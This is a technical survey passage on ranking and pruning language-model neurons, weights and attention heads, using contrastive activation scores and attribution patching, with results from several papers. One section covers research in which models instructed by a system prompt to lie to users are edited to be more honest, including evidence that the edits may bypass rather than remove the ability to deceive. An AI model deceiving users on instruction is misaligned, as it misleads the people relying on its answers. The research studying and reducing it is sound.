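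## Comparing two sets of inputs to rank weights and neurons

Contrastive FLAP ranks attention heads using pairs of prompts that differ in a few tokens. Researchers also compare inputs to rank MLP neurons and single weights, but they are often looking for broad abilities such as arithmetic or programming, which have no obvious corrupted prompt. For example, no small change to a page of Python removes the need to understand code and leaves everything else the same. Researchers therefore usually compare two unpaired sets, one of text that uses the ability and one of general text that doesn't.

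The two sets also differ in vocabulary and layout, so a neuron that responds to indentation could rank as highly as one that tracks variables. Most of these studies also reverse the usual order of pruning by removing the highest-ranked components, then check whether the ability disappears while other abilities remain.

### Neurons that are more active on one kind of text

An early version of this approach for language models is the selective pruning of Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*. They chose a "forget" set, which represents the ability to remove, and a "retain" set, which represents everything else. Each neuron's score is the ratio of its importance on the two sets:

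$$I(D,n) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} |z_n(d)|, \qquad \text{Score}(n) = \frac{I(D_{\text{forget}},n)}{I(D_{\text{retain}},n)+\epsilon}$$

Here $z_n(d)$ is the neuron's activation on item $d$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron with an average activation of 0.8 on code and 0.1 on other text scores about 8, so it is pruned before a neuron with averages of 5 and 4, which scores 1.25. The score does not include weight magnitude. The pair also tried three other measures of importance, including the standard deviation, but the mean absolute activation was the most reliable.

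They removed 2% of the MLP neurons at a time and recomputed the scores after each cut to allow for backup components. This worked slightly better than making the whole cut at once.

In Meta's OPT-6.7B model, pruning that lowered next-token accuracy on code by about 80% lowered it by 20% on the Pile, a collection of general text, with most of the code filtered out. Lighter pruning lowered accuracy by 35% on code and 5% on the filtered Pile. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text.

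They repeated the test on the channels that carry the heads' outputs. The table shows the largest gap, in percentage points, between the drop in accuracy on code and the drop on the Pile:

| Removed | OPT-1.3B | Galactica-1.3B | Pythia-1.4B | RoBERTa-355M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | 59.6 | 52.4 | 46.2 | 58.3 |
| Attention channels | 28.4 | 41.7 | 46.6 | 41.5 |

MLP neurons were more specialised in every model except Pythia. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest this is because Pythia was the only model trained without dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, but the models also differ in other ways. Removing whole heads was less selective than removing neurons or single attention channels, so a head may combine channels that serve different abilities.

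The method also worked on a narrower behaviour. Removing 6.5% of the attention channels in GPT-2 large reduced the share of its generated comments that were toxic from 3.5% to 0.3%, while perplexity rose from 18.0 to 18.5.

### Three rules for single weights

For single weights, researchers usually start from Wanda's score, the size of a weight times the norm of its input channel, and compute it separately on each set. Let $n_j^T$ and $n_j^G$ be the norms of channel $j$ on task text and general text. Each weight then has two importances:

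$$I_{ij}^T = |W_{ij}|\,n_j^T, \qquad I_{ij}^G = |W_{ij}|\,n_j^G$$

**Set difference** takes the weights that rank in the top $K$% on task text and discards any that also rank in the top $K$% on general text:

$$\text{Top}_K(I^T) \setminus \text{Top}_K(I^G)$$

*Math Neurosurgery* (Christ, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) uses this rule in MathNeuro, a method for finding the weights behind mathematical reasoning. The method ranks the weights within each layer.

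**Graded contrast** subtracts one importance from the other and ranks weights by the signed result. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, use

$$s_{ij} = v\,I_{ij}^T - (1-v)\,I_{ij}^G, \qquad v = \frac{r}{1+r}$$

The score is positive only if the channel is more than $1/r$ times as active on the task set as on the other set. With their default of $r = 0.37$, the channel must be about 2.7 times as active. Setting $r = 1$ gives plain subtraction.

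**Addition** has the opposite aim. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Easy Task-aware Pruning for Large Language Models*, want a compressed model that keeps both its general fluency and its ability on particular tasks, so they remove the weights with the lowest combined score:

$$S_{ij} = \begin{cases} I_{ij}^G + I_{ij}^T & \text{if } |n_j^G - n_j^T| \le \tau \\ \max(I_{ij}^G,\, I_{ij}^T) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

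They describe this as sorting channels into shared, general-only and task-only groups. A channel outside the shared group is scored by the larger of its two importances, which comes from the set on which it is more active. They use the square of Wanda's score, but the rule is otherwise the same. The rule has an odd jump at the threshold $\tau$. If $\tau = 0.2$, a channel with norms of 5.0 and 5.1 gets the sum of its two importances, while one with norms of 5.0 and 5.3 gets only the larger, so becoming more active on the task nearly halves its score.

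Like the appendix version of contrastive FLAP, all three rules can miss a channel that stays equally active but carries different information.

### Four weights, three choices

The example below has four weights. Set difference uses the top two weights on each input set, graded contrast uses $r = 0.5$, and addition uses $\tau = 2$.

| Weight | Size | Task norm | General norm | Task importance | General importance | Graded contrast | Addition |
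|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 | −2.67 | 19 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 6 | −1.33 | 14 |
| C | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 5 |
| D | 1 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 | −3.67 | 7 |

A and B rank highest on task text, and A and D rank highest on general text, so set difference selects B. Graded contrast ranks C first and gives it the only positive score, because C's channel is ten times as active on task text as on general text. Addition gives A the most protection and removes C first, although C is the most task-specific of the four.

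B's channel is only a third more active on task text than on general text, but set difference selects B because its general importance of 6 falls just below D's 7. If D's general importance were 5, B would rank in the top two on both sets and the rule would select nothing. C never qualifies because its small size keeps it out of the top two on task text. The rule can also exclude large weights, because they can rank highly on both sets even if their channels strongly favour the task.

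### Removing mathematics with set difference

Christ and colleagues tested set difference on five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They took 500 samples from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 500 from either RACE, a reading test, or MMLU, a general knowledge test. They then set the selected weights to zero and measured accuracy on all three tests.

Removing the top weights selected using mathematics inputs alone destroyed the models' mathematical ability and their performance on RACE and MMLU, because Wanda also gives high scores to weights that matter for all text. Removing the weights selected by set difference also eliminated mathematical ability, but reduced performance on RACE and MMLU only about as much as removing the same number of random weights. The selected weights were spread roughly evenly through the layers.

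Christ and colleagues also strengthened the selected weights, multiplying them by 1.1, or by 1.01 in the largest model. This raised GSM8K performance by 4–17% without harming performance on the other tests. The smaller gains are uncertain because the team tested each model on 200 questions, which gives a standard error of up to 3.5 percentage points, and reported the best of eight values of $K$. Scaling random weights also helped some models.

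A single sample from each set was enough to find weights whose removal hurt mathematics more than the other tests, but the side effects were larger than with 500 samples. One mathematics problem and one reading passage differ in many ways besides the need for arithmetic. More samples help to average out accidental differences, but not consistent differences between the sets, such as the number of digits. Pochinkov and Schoots raise the same problem for code, where their pruning may have removed knowledge of programming or only the ability to handle text formatted like code.

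### Graded contrast against set difference

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues reduced this problem by using paired prompts. To make models less willing to lie when instructed to, they wrote two versions of 25 general knowledge questions, one asking for a false answer and the other for a true one. The paired versions can have different lengths, so they compared average channel norms rather than subtracting activations token by token. They selected the top 4% of weights in each matrix and weakened them, set them to zero or reversed their signs, using validation data to choose the strength of the change.

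They tested the edited models on LIARS' BENCH, in which a system prompt orders the model to deceive the user. The honest rate is the share of replies that match what the model says when asked plainly. Over the five models in their main table, the honest rate averages 87.2% with graded contrast and 76.6% with set difference, compared with 62.6% for the unedited models. An instruction to be honest gave 78.4%, and adding a fixed "honesty" vector to one layer's activations gave 78.1%. (The average printed for graded contrast, 84.9%, does not match the rows above it. It seems to include a smaller OLMo model than the one listed.)

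A separate experiment isolated the selection rule. It also compared two ways of measuring a channel's activity. The per-prompt norm is computed for each prompt and then averaged, while the pooled norm treats all the prompts' tokens as one long sequence. If a channel's norm is 0 on one prompt and 10 on another, the per-prompt average is 5. The pooled norm, rescaled for the number of prompts, is $\sqrt{(0^2 + 10^2)/2} \approx 7.1$, so pooling favours channels that are very active on a few prompts. The honest rates, averaged over four models, were:

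| | Per-prompt norms | Pooled norms |
|---|---|---|
| Graded contrast | 91.0% | 92.5% |
| Set difference | 77.2% | 79.1% |

Graded contrast added 13.6 points on average, while per-prompt norms, which the team use in their own method, lowered the score by 1.7 points. For Phi-4-mini, however, the 95% interval for their method's lead over set difference with pooled norms included zero. The averages exclude a fifth model, OLMo-2-1B, because graded contrast with pooled norms failed a check for bias towards answering "true" or "false" at every strength. On that model, graded contrast with per-prompt norms scored 58.0%, almost the same as the 57.6% for set difference with pooled norms.

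The two rules selected almost entirely different weights. Their overlap (the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in either) was at most 0.04. Most of the weights in the graded selection had no effect. Only 0.1–0.8% of all weights had positive scores, and near-zero weights filled the rest of the 4%. Editing the positive-score weights alone gave the same average honest rate as editing the full selection (85.0%), while editing only the rest of the selection gave 65.1%, close to the unedited models' rate.

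Graded contrast depends heavily on $r$. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best acceptable edit had an honest rate of 93.5% at $r = 0.37$ but 65.5% at $r = 0.2$, compared with 78.9% for set difference with pooled norms. At $r = 1$, the method is plain subtraction, which selects many channels that are only slightly more active on the target prompts and are needed for everything else. Halving the weights selected this way raised perplexity more than tenfold in all three models tested. The team took $r$ from an earlier search and fixed the set-difference cut-off at 4%, so part of the 13.6 points could reflect a better choice of threshold.

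As a side effect, the edits lowered accuracy on MMLU by 3.4 points on average and by 8.4 on Llama. They also reduced Llama's compliance with legitimate requests for false statements, such as lines for a character in a story, from 97% to 68%.

### Addition and task-aware calibration

Tian and colleagues tested addition on Qwen-3 32B. Their general set was 128 samples of web text, and their task set was 128 samples from the training questions of MMLU, MedQA (medical exam questions) and ARC (school science questions). Using task examples to compute a compression score is called task-aware calibration. The baseline was Wanda with the web text alone.

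| Sparsity | Mean accuracy, Wanda | Mean accuracy, addition | Perplexity, Wanda | Perplexity, addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.46% | 72.46% | 6.45 | 6.45 |
| 50% | 67.34% | 68.36% | 8.38 | 8.45 |
| 75% | 34.00% | 35.37% | 23.72 | 28.47 |
| 90% | 24.80% | 25.55% | 1,856 | 1,281 |

The gains are between 0.75 and 1.4 points. At 50% sparsity, MMLU accuracy fell slightly, from 76.93% to 76.58%, while accuracy on the other two tests improved. At 90%, both models score near 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing on four-choice questions. Addition improved mean accuracy by only 0.3 to 0.4 points with two patterns of 50% sparsity that suit graphics hardware.

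Tian and colleagues did not compare their rule with Wanda calibrated on the task questions alone or on a simple mixture of both sets. The small improvement may therefore come from including task data rather than from how the rule combines the scores.

### Is the behaviour stored in the selected weights?

Even if removing a few weights eliminates an ability and leaves others intact, the ability may not have been stored in those weights. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that pruning is more likely than other methods to erase a behaviour rather than hide it, but they did not test how easily retraining could restore it.

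Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of claim in *Finding Dori* on diffusion models, which generate images from text by gradually removing noise. Stable Diffusion v1.4 memorised some of its training images and reproduces them almost exactly when given their captions. An earlier method by Chavhan and colleagues uses Wanda to find the weights responsible. It scores MLP weights on the caption and on an empty prompt, then removes the 1% whose scores stand out most on the caption. Another method, NeMo, looks for neurons with unusually high activations on the caption.

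Kowalczuk and colleagues pruned the model with each method and then searched for another input that would make the pruned model generate the image again. The model converts a caption into a text embedding, an array of numbers that guides the generation. They started from the original caption's embedding and adjusted it in 50 small steps to reproduce the image. They counted an image as retained if at least one of ten generated images was a close copy of it.

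| | Retained with the original caption | Retained with the adjusted embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model, memorised images | 98% | not reported |
| After pruning with Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| After pruning with NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Intact model, images it had not memorised | 0% | 0% |

The last row is a control, because a flexible enough embedding could describe any image to the model in detail, and the test would then show nothing about memory. Images that the model had not memorised took more than 500 steps to reproduce, so 50 steps were too few. Most of the images that Wanda seemed to have erased were therefore still in the remaining weights. On Stable Diffusion v2.0, the share retained after pruning with Wanda rose from 0% to 53%.

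The team also found that the selected weights depend on the input used to find them. They created 100 embeddings that all produced the same memorised image and ran the selection on each. For Wanda, the overlap between two selections was below 0.6 in most layers, about the same as for captions of different images. Two random selections of 1% of the weights would overlap by only about 0.005, so the selections may still share a core of weights, but that core does not seem to be specific to any one image.

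Removing 10% of the weights instead of 1% eliminated the images but badly damaged the model's other output. Fine-tuning all the weights against many adjusted embeddings worked better, leaving 2% of the images retrievable without lowering image quality.

These results suggest that Wanda found weights on one route from a caption to the image, and that the model had others. This may not carry over directly to abilities such as arithmetic, because a memorised image is a single item and an adjusted embedding need not match any real caption. Still, language models show a similar pattern. When a conversation already contained a false answer, the edits of Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues no longer made Phi-4-mini or Falcon3-3B more honest than the unedited models, although they still made two other models more honest. The researchers suggest that their edit bypasses the ability to lie without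 removing it.

They also found that the location of the selected weights poorly predicts where the edit takes effect. In three of their models, the positive-score weights were spread across the layers or concentrated in later ones, but most of the effect came from editing the first half of the network.

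## Weighting activation differences by their effect on the output

A component's activations can change a lot between clean and corrupted prompts without affecting the model's answer. Contrastive FLAP still scores such a component highly because it measures only the size of the change. An attribution score also accounts for the effect by multiplying the change by the gradient of the task metric, which measures how strongly the metric responds to a small change in each activation.

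### From patching to a gradient

Activation patching replaces a head's clean activation $a$ with its corrupted activation $\tilde{a}$ and measures the change in a metric $m$, such as the logit difference. If the replacement is a small change, we can estimate its effect without running the model again. To first order,

$$m(\tilde{a}) - m(a) \approx (\tilde{a} - a) \cdot \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{\text{clean}}$$

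The right-hand side is the attribution score. The activation has one entry for each of the head's channels at each token position, and the dot product multiplies each entry's change by its gradient and sums the products. The score is negative for a head such as a name mover, because patching it would lower the logit difference, and positive for a negative name mover. Some papers subtract in the opposite order, which reverses the signs.

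Suppose that an activation has two entries and that the gradient at the clean run is (0, 2):

| Change in activation | Size of the change | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| (0, −1) | 1 | −2 |

Ranking by size puts the first change far ahead of the others, although the first entry has no effect on the metric. Attribution gives this change a score of zero, and it also distinguishes the second change from the third, which is the same size but has the opposite effect. If two heads in the same layer changed in these two ways, their scores would add up to zero, which is also the first-order effect of patching both.

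Writing the change as $\Delta = \tilde{a} - a$ and the gradient as $g$ shows what the extra factor contributes:

$$|\Delta \cdot g| = \|\Delta\|\,\|g\|\,|\cos\theta|$$

A difference score measures $\|\Delta\|$, the size of the change in a component's output between the two prompts. Contrastive FLAP multiplies it by weights that are a rough local substitute for $\|g\|$, the size of the gradient. Neither score accounts for $\theta$, the angle between the change and the direction that matters to the answer. Weighting by the gradient can rank a head with a small but influential change above one with a large but irrelevant change. But the attribution score is still zero when $\Delta$ is zero, so it misses a previous-token head whose output is identical on both prompts.

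Attribution also requires the researcher to specify right and wrong answers for its metric, while a difference score can rank heads using only the prompts.

### Head importance as a special case

An earlier version of this score comes from Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, who pruned attention heads from two models. One translated English into French. The other was BERT, which they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They multiplied each head's output $a_h$ by a mask $\xi_h$, equal to 1 for a head they kept and 0 for one they removed, and measured how sensitive the loss $\mathcal{L}$ was to the mask:

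$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_x\left|a_h \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_h}\right|$$

The second expression follows from the chain rule, because changing the mask scales the whole output vector. It also equals the absolute value of the attribution score when $\tilde{a} = 0$. Head importance therefore estimates the effect of zero ablation on the loss.

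A head's importance is calculated by taking the absolute value of its effect on the loss for each input, then averaging. If removing a head would raise the loss by 2 on half the inputs and lower it by 2 on the other half, the signed effects would average to zero, but the head's importance would be 2. Michel and colleagues found that taking the absolute value before averaging was crucial.

Conmy and colleagues generalised the score by letting the mask blend two activations, $\xi a + (1-\xi)\tilde{a}$, so that a mask of 0 gives the corrupted activation instead of zero. Differentiating with respect to the mask now gives

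$$I_C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\left(C(x_i) - C(x_i')\right) \cdot \frac{\partial F(x_i)}{\partial C(x_i)}\right|$$

where $C(x_i)$ and $C(x_i')$ are a component's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts and $F$ is any task metric. Apart from the absolute value, this is the attribution score. The replacement matters for a head whose output is always the same: it can score highly if the replacement is zero, but it scores nothing if the replacement is its corrupted activation.

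Both teams also divide the scores in each layer by that layer's overall norm, which hides differences between layers much as FLAP's standardisation does.

Michel and colleagues removed heads in steps of 10% of the total. They could prune 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's with no noticeable loss, but performance fell sharply beyond that. Ranking heads by importance worked better than ranking them by the measured effect of removing each one alone, even though importance only estimates such an effect. One likely reason is that most of the measured effects were too small to rank reliably. The translation model's encoder, which reads the English sentence, has 96 self-attention heads. Removing a single head changed translation quality significantly in only eight cases, and in four of those quality improved.

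Conmy and colleagues checked how well their version separated the connections in published circuits from all the others, using the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance. With each task's own metric, the score was 0.836 on IOI, 0.821 on Docstring and 0.706 on Greater-Than. They also meant to compare zero and corrupted replacements, but the printed results for the two are identical to three decimal places on all five tasks tested. Such a match would be very unlikely if the rankings differed, so these figures don't show which replacement is better.

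### Two forward passes and one backward pass

Attribution scores are cheap because a single backward pass yields the gradient for every activation in the model. *Attribution Patching*, the post that introduced the method under that name, describes the procedure:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save all activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and save all activations.
3. Run one backward pass from the metric and save the gradients.
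4. For each component, multiply the difference in activations by the gradient and add up the entries.

The post takes the gradient at the corrupted run, so it estimates the effect of restoring a clean activation. The method above takes the gradient at the clean run, so it estimates the effect of corrupting an activation.

Attribution needs two forward passes and one backward pass, which takes about as much compute as two more forward passes, so the total is about four however many components there are. Patching each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads at each of 100 token positions would take 120,000 forward passes, 30,000 times as many. The difference is smaller with fewer components. Patching each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads at all positions at once takes only about 36 times as much compute as attribution. Researchers can also reduce the number of patching passes by splitting only the most important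 heads by position. Contrastive FLAP already needs both forward passes, so attribution adds only the backward pass.

The same three passes can score connections as well. Because each component adds its output to the residual stream, a change in the sender's output changes the receiver's input by the same amount. Edge attribution patching (EAP), developed by Aaquib Syed, Can Rager and Arthur Conmy, therefore multiplies the sender's difference by the gradient at the receiver's input:

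$$s(u \to v) = (x_u - x_u') \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_v}$$

Here $x_u$ and $x_u'$ are the sender's clean and corrupted outputs, $x_v$ is the receiver's input and $\mathcal{L}$ is the task metric.

According to *Attribution Patching*, the estimate is decent for small activations such as head outputs but bad for large ones such as the whole residual stream. The post recommends using attribution to shortlist components and then confirming them with real patching. When shortlisting, missing an important component is worse than including an unimportant one, because patching can later rule out the unimportant one.

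### Flat gradients

A gradient describes how the metric behaves close to the current activation. If the metric is flat there, the attribution score is near zero, even when replacing the activation with the corrupted one would change the answer.

Attention heads can easily produce flat regions. A head computes a score for each token and converts the scores into attention weights with the softmax function. The slope of a weight $p$ with respect to its own score is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ but only about 0.01 when $p = 0.99$. A head that already gives nearly all its attention to one token therefore hardly responds to a small change in its query, although a large change could shift its attention to another token.

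Redundancy can have the same effect. Suppose that two heads in the same layer each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and that the metric is their sum, capped at 1.2. On the clean prompt the sum is 2, well above the cap. Corrupting both heads lowers the metric by 1.2, but the methods disagree about how much each head contributes:

| Method | Contribution of each head |
|---|---|
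| Patching one head | 0.2 |
| Gradient at the clean run | 0 |
| Gradient at the corrupted run | 1 |
| Gradient averaged between the two runs | 0.6 |

In the clean run, slightly reducing either head's output would leave the sum above the cap, so both gradients are zero. In the corrupted run, the sum is far below the cap, so both gradients are 1 and overstate the effect. If we move both heads' outputs steadily from their corrupted values to their clean values, each gradient is 1 for the first 60% of the way and 0 after that, for an average of 0.6. Weighting each head's activation difference by this average gives two contributions that add up to the full effect of 1.2.

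This is the idea behind EAP-IG, which applies a technique called integrated gradients to EAP. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the score as

$$s_{\text{IG}}(u \to v) = (x_u - x_u') \cdot \bar{g}_v, \qquad \bar{g}_v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} g_v\big(x_v' + \tfrac{k}{N}(x_v - x_v')\big)$$

where $g_v(z)$ is the gradient of the metric with respect to the receiver's input when that input equals $z$, and $N$ is the number of steps between the corrupted and clean activations. The cost grows with the number of steps but still doesn't depend on the number of components. The average can miss a problem if most of the path itself is flat. A variant called EAP-GP therefore follows a path that adapts to the model instead of a straight line, at roughly twice the cost of EAP-IG for the same number of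 steps.

The choice of metric can also make every gradient zero. KL divergence measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. If we use it to compare an altered model with the original, it is at its minimum of zero in the clean run, where nothing has been altered, so its gradient there is zero for every component. A first-order score at the clean run needs a metric that isn't at a minimum there, such as the logit difference.

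### Averaged and single gradients in practice

Seth and colleagues compared EAP with EAP-IG on IOI, removing the 30% of components with the lowest scores. They then gave the removed components either their corrupted activations or zero and measured how much of the gap in logit difference between the clean and corrupted prompts remained:

| Model and components | Replacement | EAP | EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|
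| GPT-2 small, heads and MLPs | Corrupted | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-2 small, heads and MLPs | Zero | 88% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, heads and MLPs | Corrupted | 96% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, heads and MLPs | Zero | 22% | 35% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, neurons | Corrupted | 89% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, neurons | Zero | −35% | 24% |

Averaging the gradient, as EAP-IG does, brought no benefit over EAP in GPT-2 small, where both methods placed nine of the 15 reference IOI heads among their top 15 components. In Llama the averaging helped, most clearly for neurons, where zeroing the components that EAP rejected pushed the model's performance below its corrupted baseline. Finding the neuron circuit took 147 seconds with EAP-IG and 77 with EAP. These results come from one seed, and finding a circuit that still contains 70% of the model is an easy test.

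A harder test comes from Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, which covers eight models with up to 4 billion parameters on IOI, induction, Docstring and subject–verb agreement. For each ranking, Senthil Kumar looked for the smallest set of connections whose accuracy stayed within 5 percentage points of the full model's. The paper's own method, condensation, retrains the model slightly after each cut so that the behaviour fits into fewer connections. The condensed circuits serve as a common yardstick:

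| Ranking of connections in the original model | Average size, relative to the condensed circuit |
|---|---|
| Random | 103 times |
| EAP | 18.4 times |
| EAP-GP | 10.6 times |
| EAP-IG | 8.1 times |
| EAP-IG, rescored after each cut | 7.4 times |

By these figures, EAP circuits were about 5.6 times smaller than those from a random order, and EAP-IG circuits were 2.3 times smaller than EAP circuits. So both the ranking and the averaged gradient matter a great deal at high sparsity. Senthil Kumar adapted the published formulas, interpolating between open and closed connections rather than between input embeddings, so the gap could differ with the original code.

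The order of cuts also matters when the model is retrained. When Senthil Kumar kept the retraining but cut connections in random order, the circuits were a median of 50 times larger than with EAP-IG. When the order was reversed, so that the highest-scoring connections were removed first, no cut passed the accuracy check.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, the gradient-based ranking found a 61-head circuit without retraining. The circuit contained 25 of the 26 heads identified by Wang and colleagues, whereas 61 heads chosen at random would include 11 of them on average. The ranking therefore had high recall, but like contrastive FLAP, it left many extra heads to explain, in this case 36 with no published role.

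Senthil Kumar also cites MIB, a benchmark that Aaron Mueller and colleagues published in 2025 to compare interpretability methods. EAP-IG generally performed best in the part that tests how well methods locate circuits.

### Rescoring after each cut

A gradient is only valid for the model in which it was computed. The two redundant heads in the example both have a gradient of zero at the clean run, so removing every component with a score of zero would remove both and destroy the behaviour. If we remove only one, the sum falls to 1, below the cap, and the other head's gradient rises from 0 to 1. Recomputing the scores after the first removal would therefore prevent the second head from being pruned.

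Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, used this approach to study how Gemma-2 2B learns a task from examples in its prompt, such as countries paired with their capitals. They made corrupted prompts by replacing the words in the examples and the final query with random words, and treated the same head at different positions in the prompt as separate components. Their procedure was:

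1. Compute the attribution score of every remaining head, using the loss on the right answer as the metric.
2. Give the lowest-scoring 20% of those heads their corrupted outputs.
3. Score the remaining heads again in the altered model and repeat.
4. Stop when the loss has more than doubled or accuracy has fallen by more than 10%, and return to the last version within both limits.

Each round keeps 80% of the remaining heads, so ten rounds would leave about 11% of the original number. After pruning heads, they used EAP to prune the connections between them, with a tighter limit on the loss. They didn't tune these limits extensively.

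A separate test gave the result some support. Bakalova and colleagues identified "function vector" heads, whose outputs most increase the probability of the right answer when copied into prompts with shuffled examples. Most of the ten strongest heads for each task were in the pruned circuits. However, they didn't report results for scoring the heads only once.

Rescoring seems to make little difference when the model's weights stay fixed. In *Circuit Condensation*, rescoring after each cut reduced the average circuit size from 8.1 to 7.4 times the size of the condensed circuit, or about 9%. Pochinkov and Schoots found only a slight benefit from recomputing their neuron scores.

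Rescoring seems to matter more when researchers retrain the model between cuts. Senthil Kumar used shorter pruning procedures to reach the same number of connections as the condensed circuits. For circuits of at most 16 connections, cutting everything at once from a single ranking gave a median accuracy of 3%. Five cuts, each followed by retraining and rescoring, gave 45%, and the full procedure gave 97%. For circuits of more than 200 connections, five cuts did as well as the full procedure. The procedures also differ in how often and for how long they retrain the model, so rescoring may account for only part of the gap.

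### Activation size against attribution in transcoders

Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) tested the scores on transcoders in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*. A transcoder is a separately trained network that reproduces the output of MLP blocks using a large set of features, few of which are active at once. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature can write to several later layers. A transcoder can have millions of features, and explaining each one costs money, so they pruned the features first and explained only those that remained.

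Their attribution score for feature $f$ at token $t$ adds up its estimated effect through every place $s$ to which it writes:

$$S(f,t) = \sum_s \left(\Delta a_f(t)\, W_f^{(s)}\right) \cdot \nabla_{h_s(t)}\mathcal{L}$$

Here $\Delta a_f(t)$ is the difference between the feature's clean and corrupted activations, $W_f^{(s)}$ is the vector it writes at $s$, and the last factor is the gradient of the metric there. For comparison, they ranked features by the size of their clean activations and by the measured effect of patching each feature separately. They kept a fixed number of features per prompt and computed the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the pruned replacement's, where lower is better. Each cell gives the result with 50 features and then with 200:

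| Task and model | Activation size | Attribution | Patching each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 1.59, 1.32 | 1.33, 0.85 | 1.26, 1.22 |
| IOI, Gemma-2-2B | 1.29, 1.18 | 0.91, 0.52 | 0.81, 0.76 |
| Docstring, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.88, 0.85 | 0.78, 0.53 | 0.78, 0.76 |
| Docstring, Gemma-2-2B | 0.43, 0.43 | 0.41, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.39 |

Choosing features by attribution did better than choosing them by activation size in every case, and with 200 features its divergence was 30% to 56% lower. On both Docstring tests and on IOI in Gemma, 50 features chosen by attribution matched the original model better than 200 chosen by size. But 200 features chosen by attribution restored only 43% of the logit difference on IOI in Llama and 55% in Gemma.

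This result favours attribution over activation size, but it doesn't show that attribution beats a difference score. The size ranking used clean activations alone, while the attribution ranking added the comparison with corrupted prompts and the gradient, either of which could explain the improvement. A ranking by $|\Delta a_f(t)|$ would have separated their effects.

As in Michel and colleagues' experiment, estimating effects sometimes ranked components better than measuring them directly. Patching each feature worked slightly better than attribution for the first 50 features in most cases, but hardly improved after that. Chen and colleagues explain that the transcoder is very robust to changes in a single feature. Patching most features one at a time therefore has almost no measurable effect, which gives little basis for ranking them.

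Attribution also scores each feature separately and can miss pairs that matter only together. Chen and colleagues measured this for features near the cut-off by comparing the effect $\mathcal{M}$ of restoring two features together with the sum of their separate effects:

$$\text{Syn}(b,c) = \mathcal{M}(\{b,c\}) - \mathcal{M}(\{b\}) - \mathcal{M}(\{c\})$$

They tested each borderline feature $b$ with eight features $c$ already in the selection and raised its score if the pairs tended to help each other. With 50 features, this lowered the divergence on IOI from 1.33 to 1.22 in Llama and from 0.91 to 0.82 in Gemma. With 200 features it made no difference on IOI, probably because most of the borderline features were included anyway.

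### Attribution scores for compression

Attribution scores for circuits don't necessarily make good compression scores. Seth and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and measured its accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. Their toolkit, CircuitKIT, can pass scores to the compression library LLM-Pruner, but in this test they set 30% of the attention heads and MLP blocks to zero. The standard scores they tested included magnitude, Wanda and a Taylor score, which uses gradients to estimate how much the loss would change if the weights were zero.

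| Score | Accuracy kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 102.7% | 93.6 |
| EAP-GP | 92.7% | 56.0 |
| EAP | 86.6% | 90.0 |
| EAP-IG | 57.1% | 35.5 |
| Random | 51.9% | about 340,000 |
| Magnitude | 50.1% | 3,335 |
| Wanda | 50.1% | about 13,000 |

The intact model had an accuracy of 75.5% and a perplexity of 11.05, and the other percentages are shares of that accuracy. The Taylor score did best. A circuit method that trains a mask to learn which components to keep, instead of using attribution, came second with 98.6%.

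The accuracy figures overstate how well the pruned models did, because guessing at random between yes and no would keep 66% of the intact model's accuracy. The models pruned by magnitude and Wanda were right only 37.8% of the time. Seth and colleagues describe their outputs as degenerate, and the matching scores suggest that both models gave the same answer to every question. If so, always giving the opposite answer would be right 62.2% of the time and keep 82% of the intact model's accuracy. EAP's 86.6% would then be only a little better than a constant answer, and EAP-IG's 57.1% is worse than random guessing.

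One likely reason for Taylor's lead is that it estimates the effect of setting weights to zero, which is what the pruning did. EAP and its variants estimate the effect of switching to corrupted activations, so a component that the model relies on equally for both prompts gets a low score, even though zeroing it can do serious damage. This doesn't fully explain EAP-IG's results. The model pruned with EAP-IG failed at the task but had the lowest perplexity of any pruned model tested, so it still handled ordinary text better than the others.

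Among ten scores, those whose circuits best reproduced the behaviour with corrupted activations tended to keep less accuracy after pruning (rank correlation −0.78). This result comes from one model, one task and one seed, and Seth and colleagues report that the correlation changes sign on other tasks.

The ranking mattered less for fine-tuning. The team trained only the top-scoring 30% of components on BoolQ and compared the results with those from training a random 30%. Over 16 combinations of score and model, the average difference in accuracy was −0.1 percentage points. A poor ranking does less harm in fine-tuning because the unselected components stay in the model.

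## Removing components one by one, and learning which to keep

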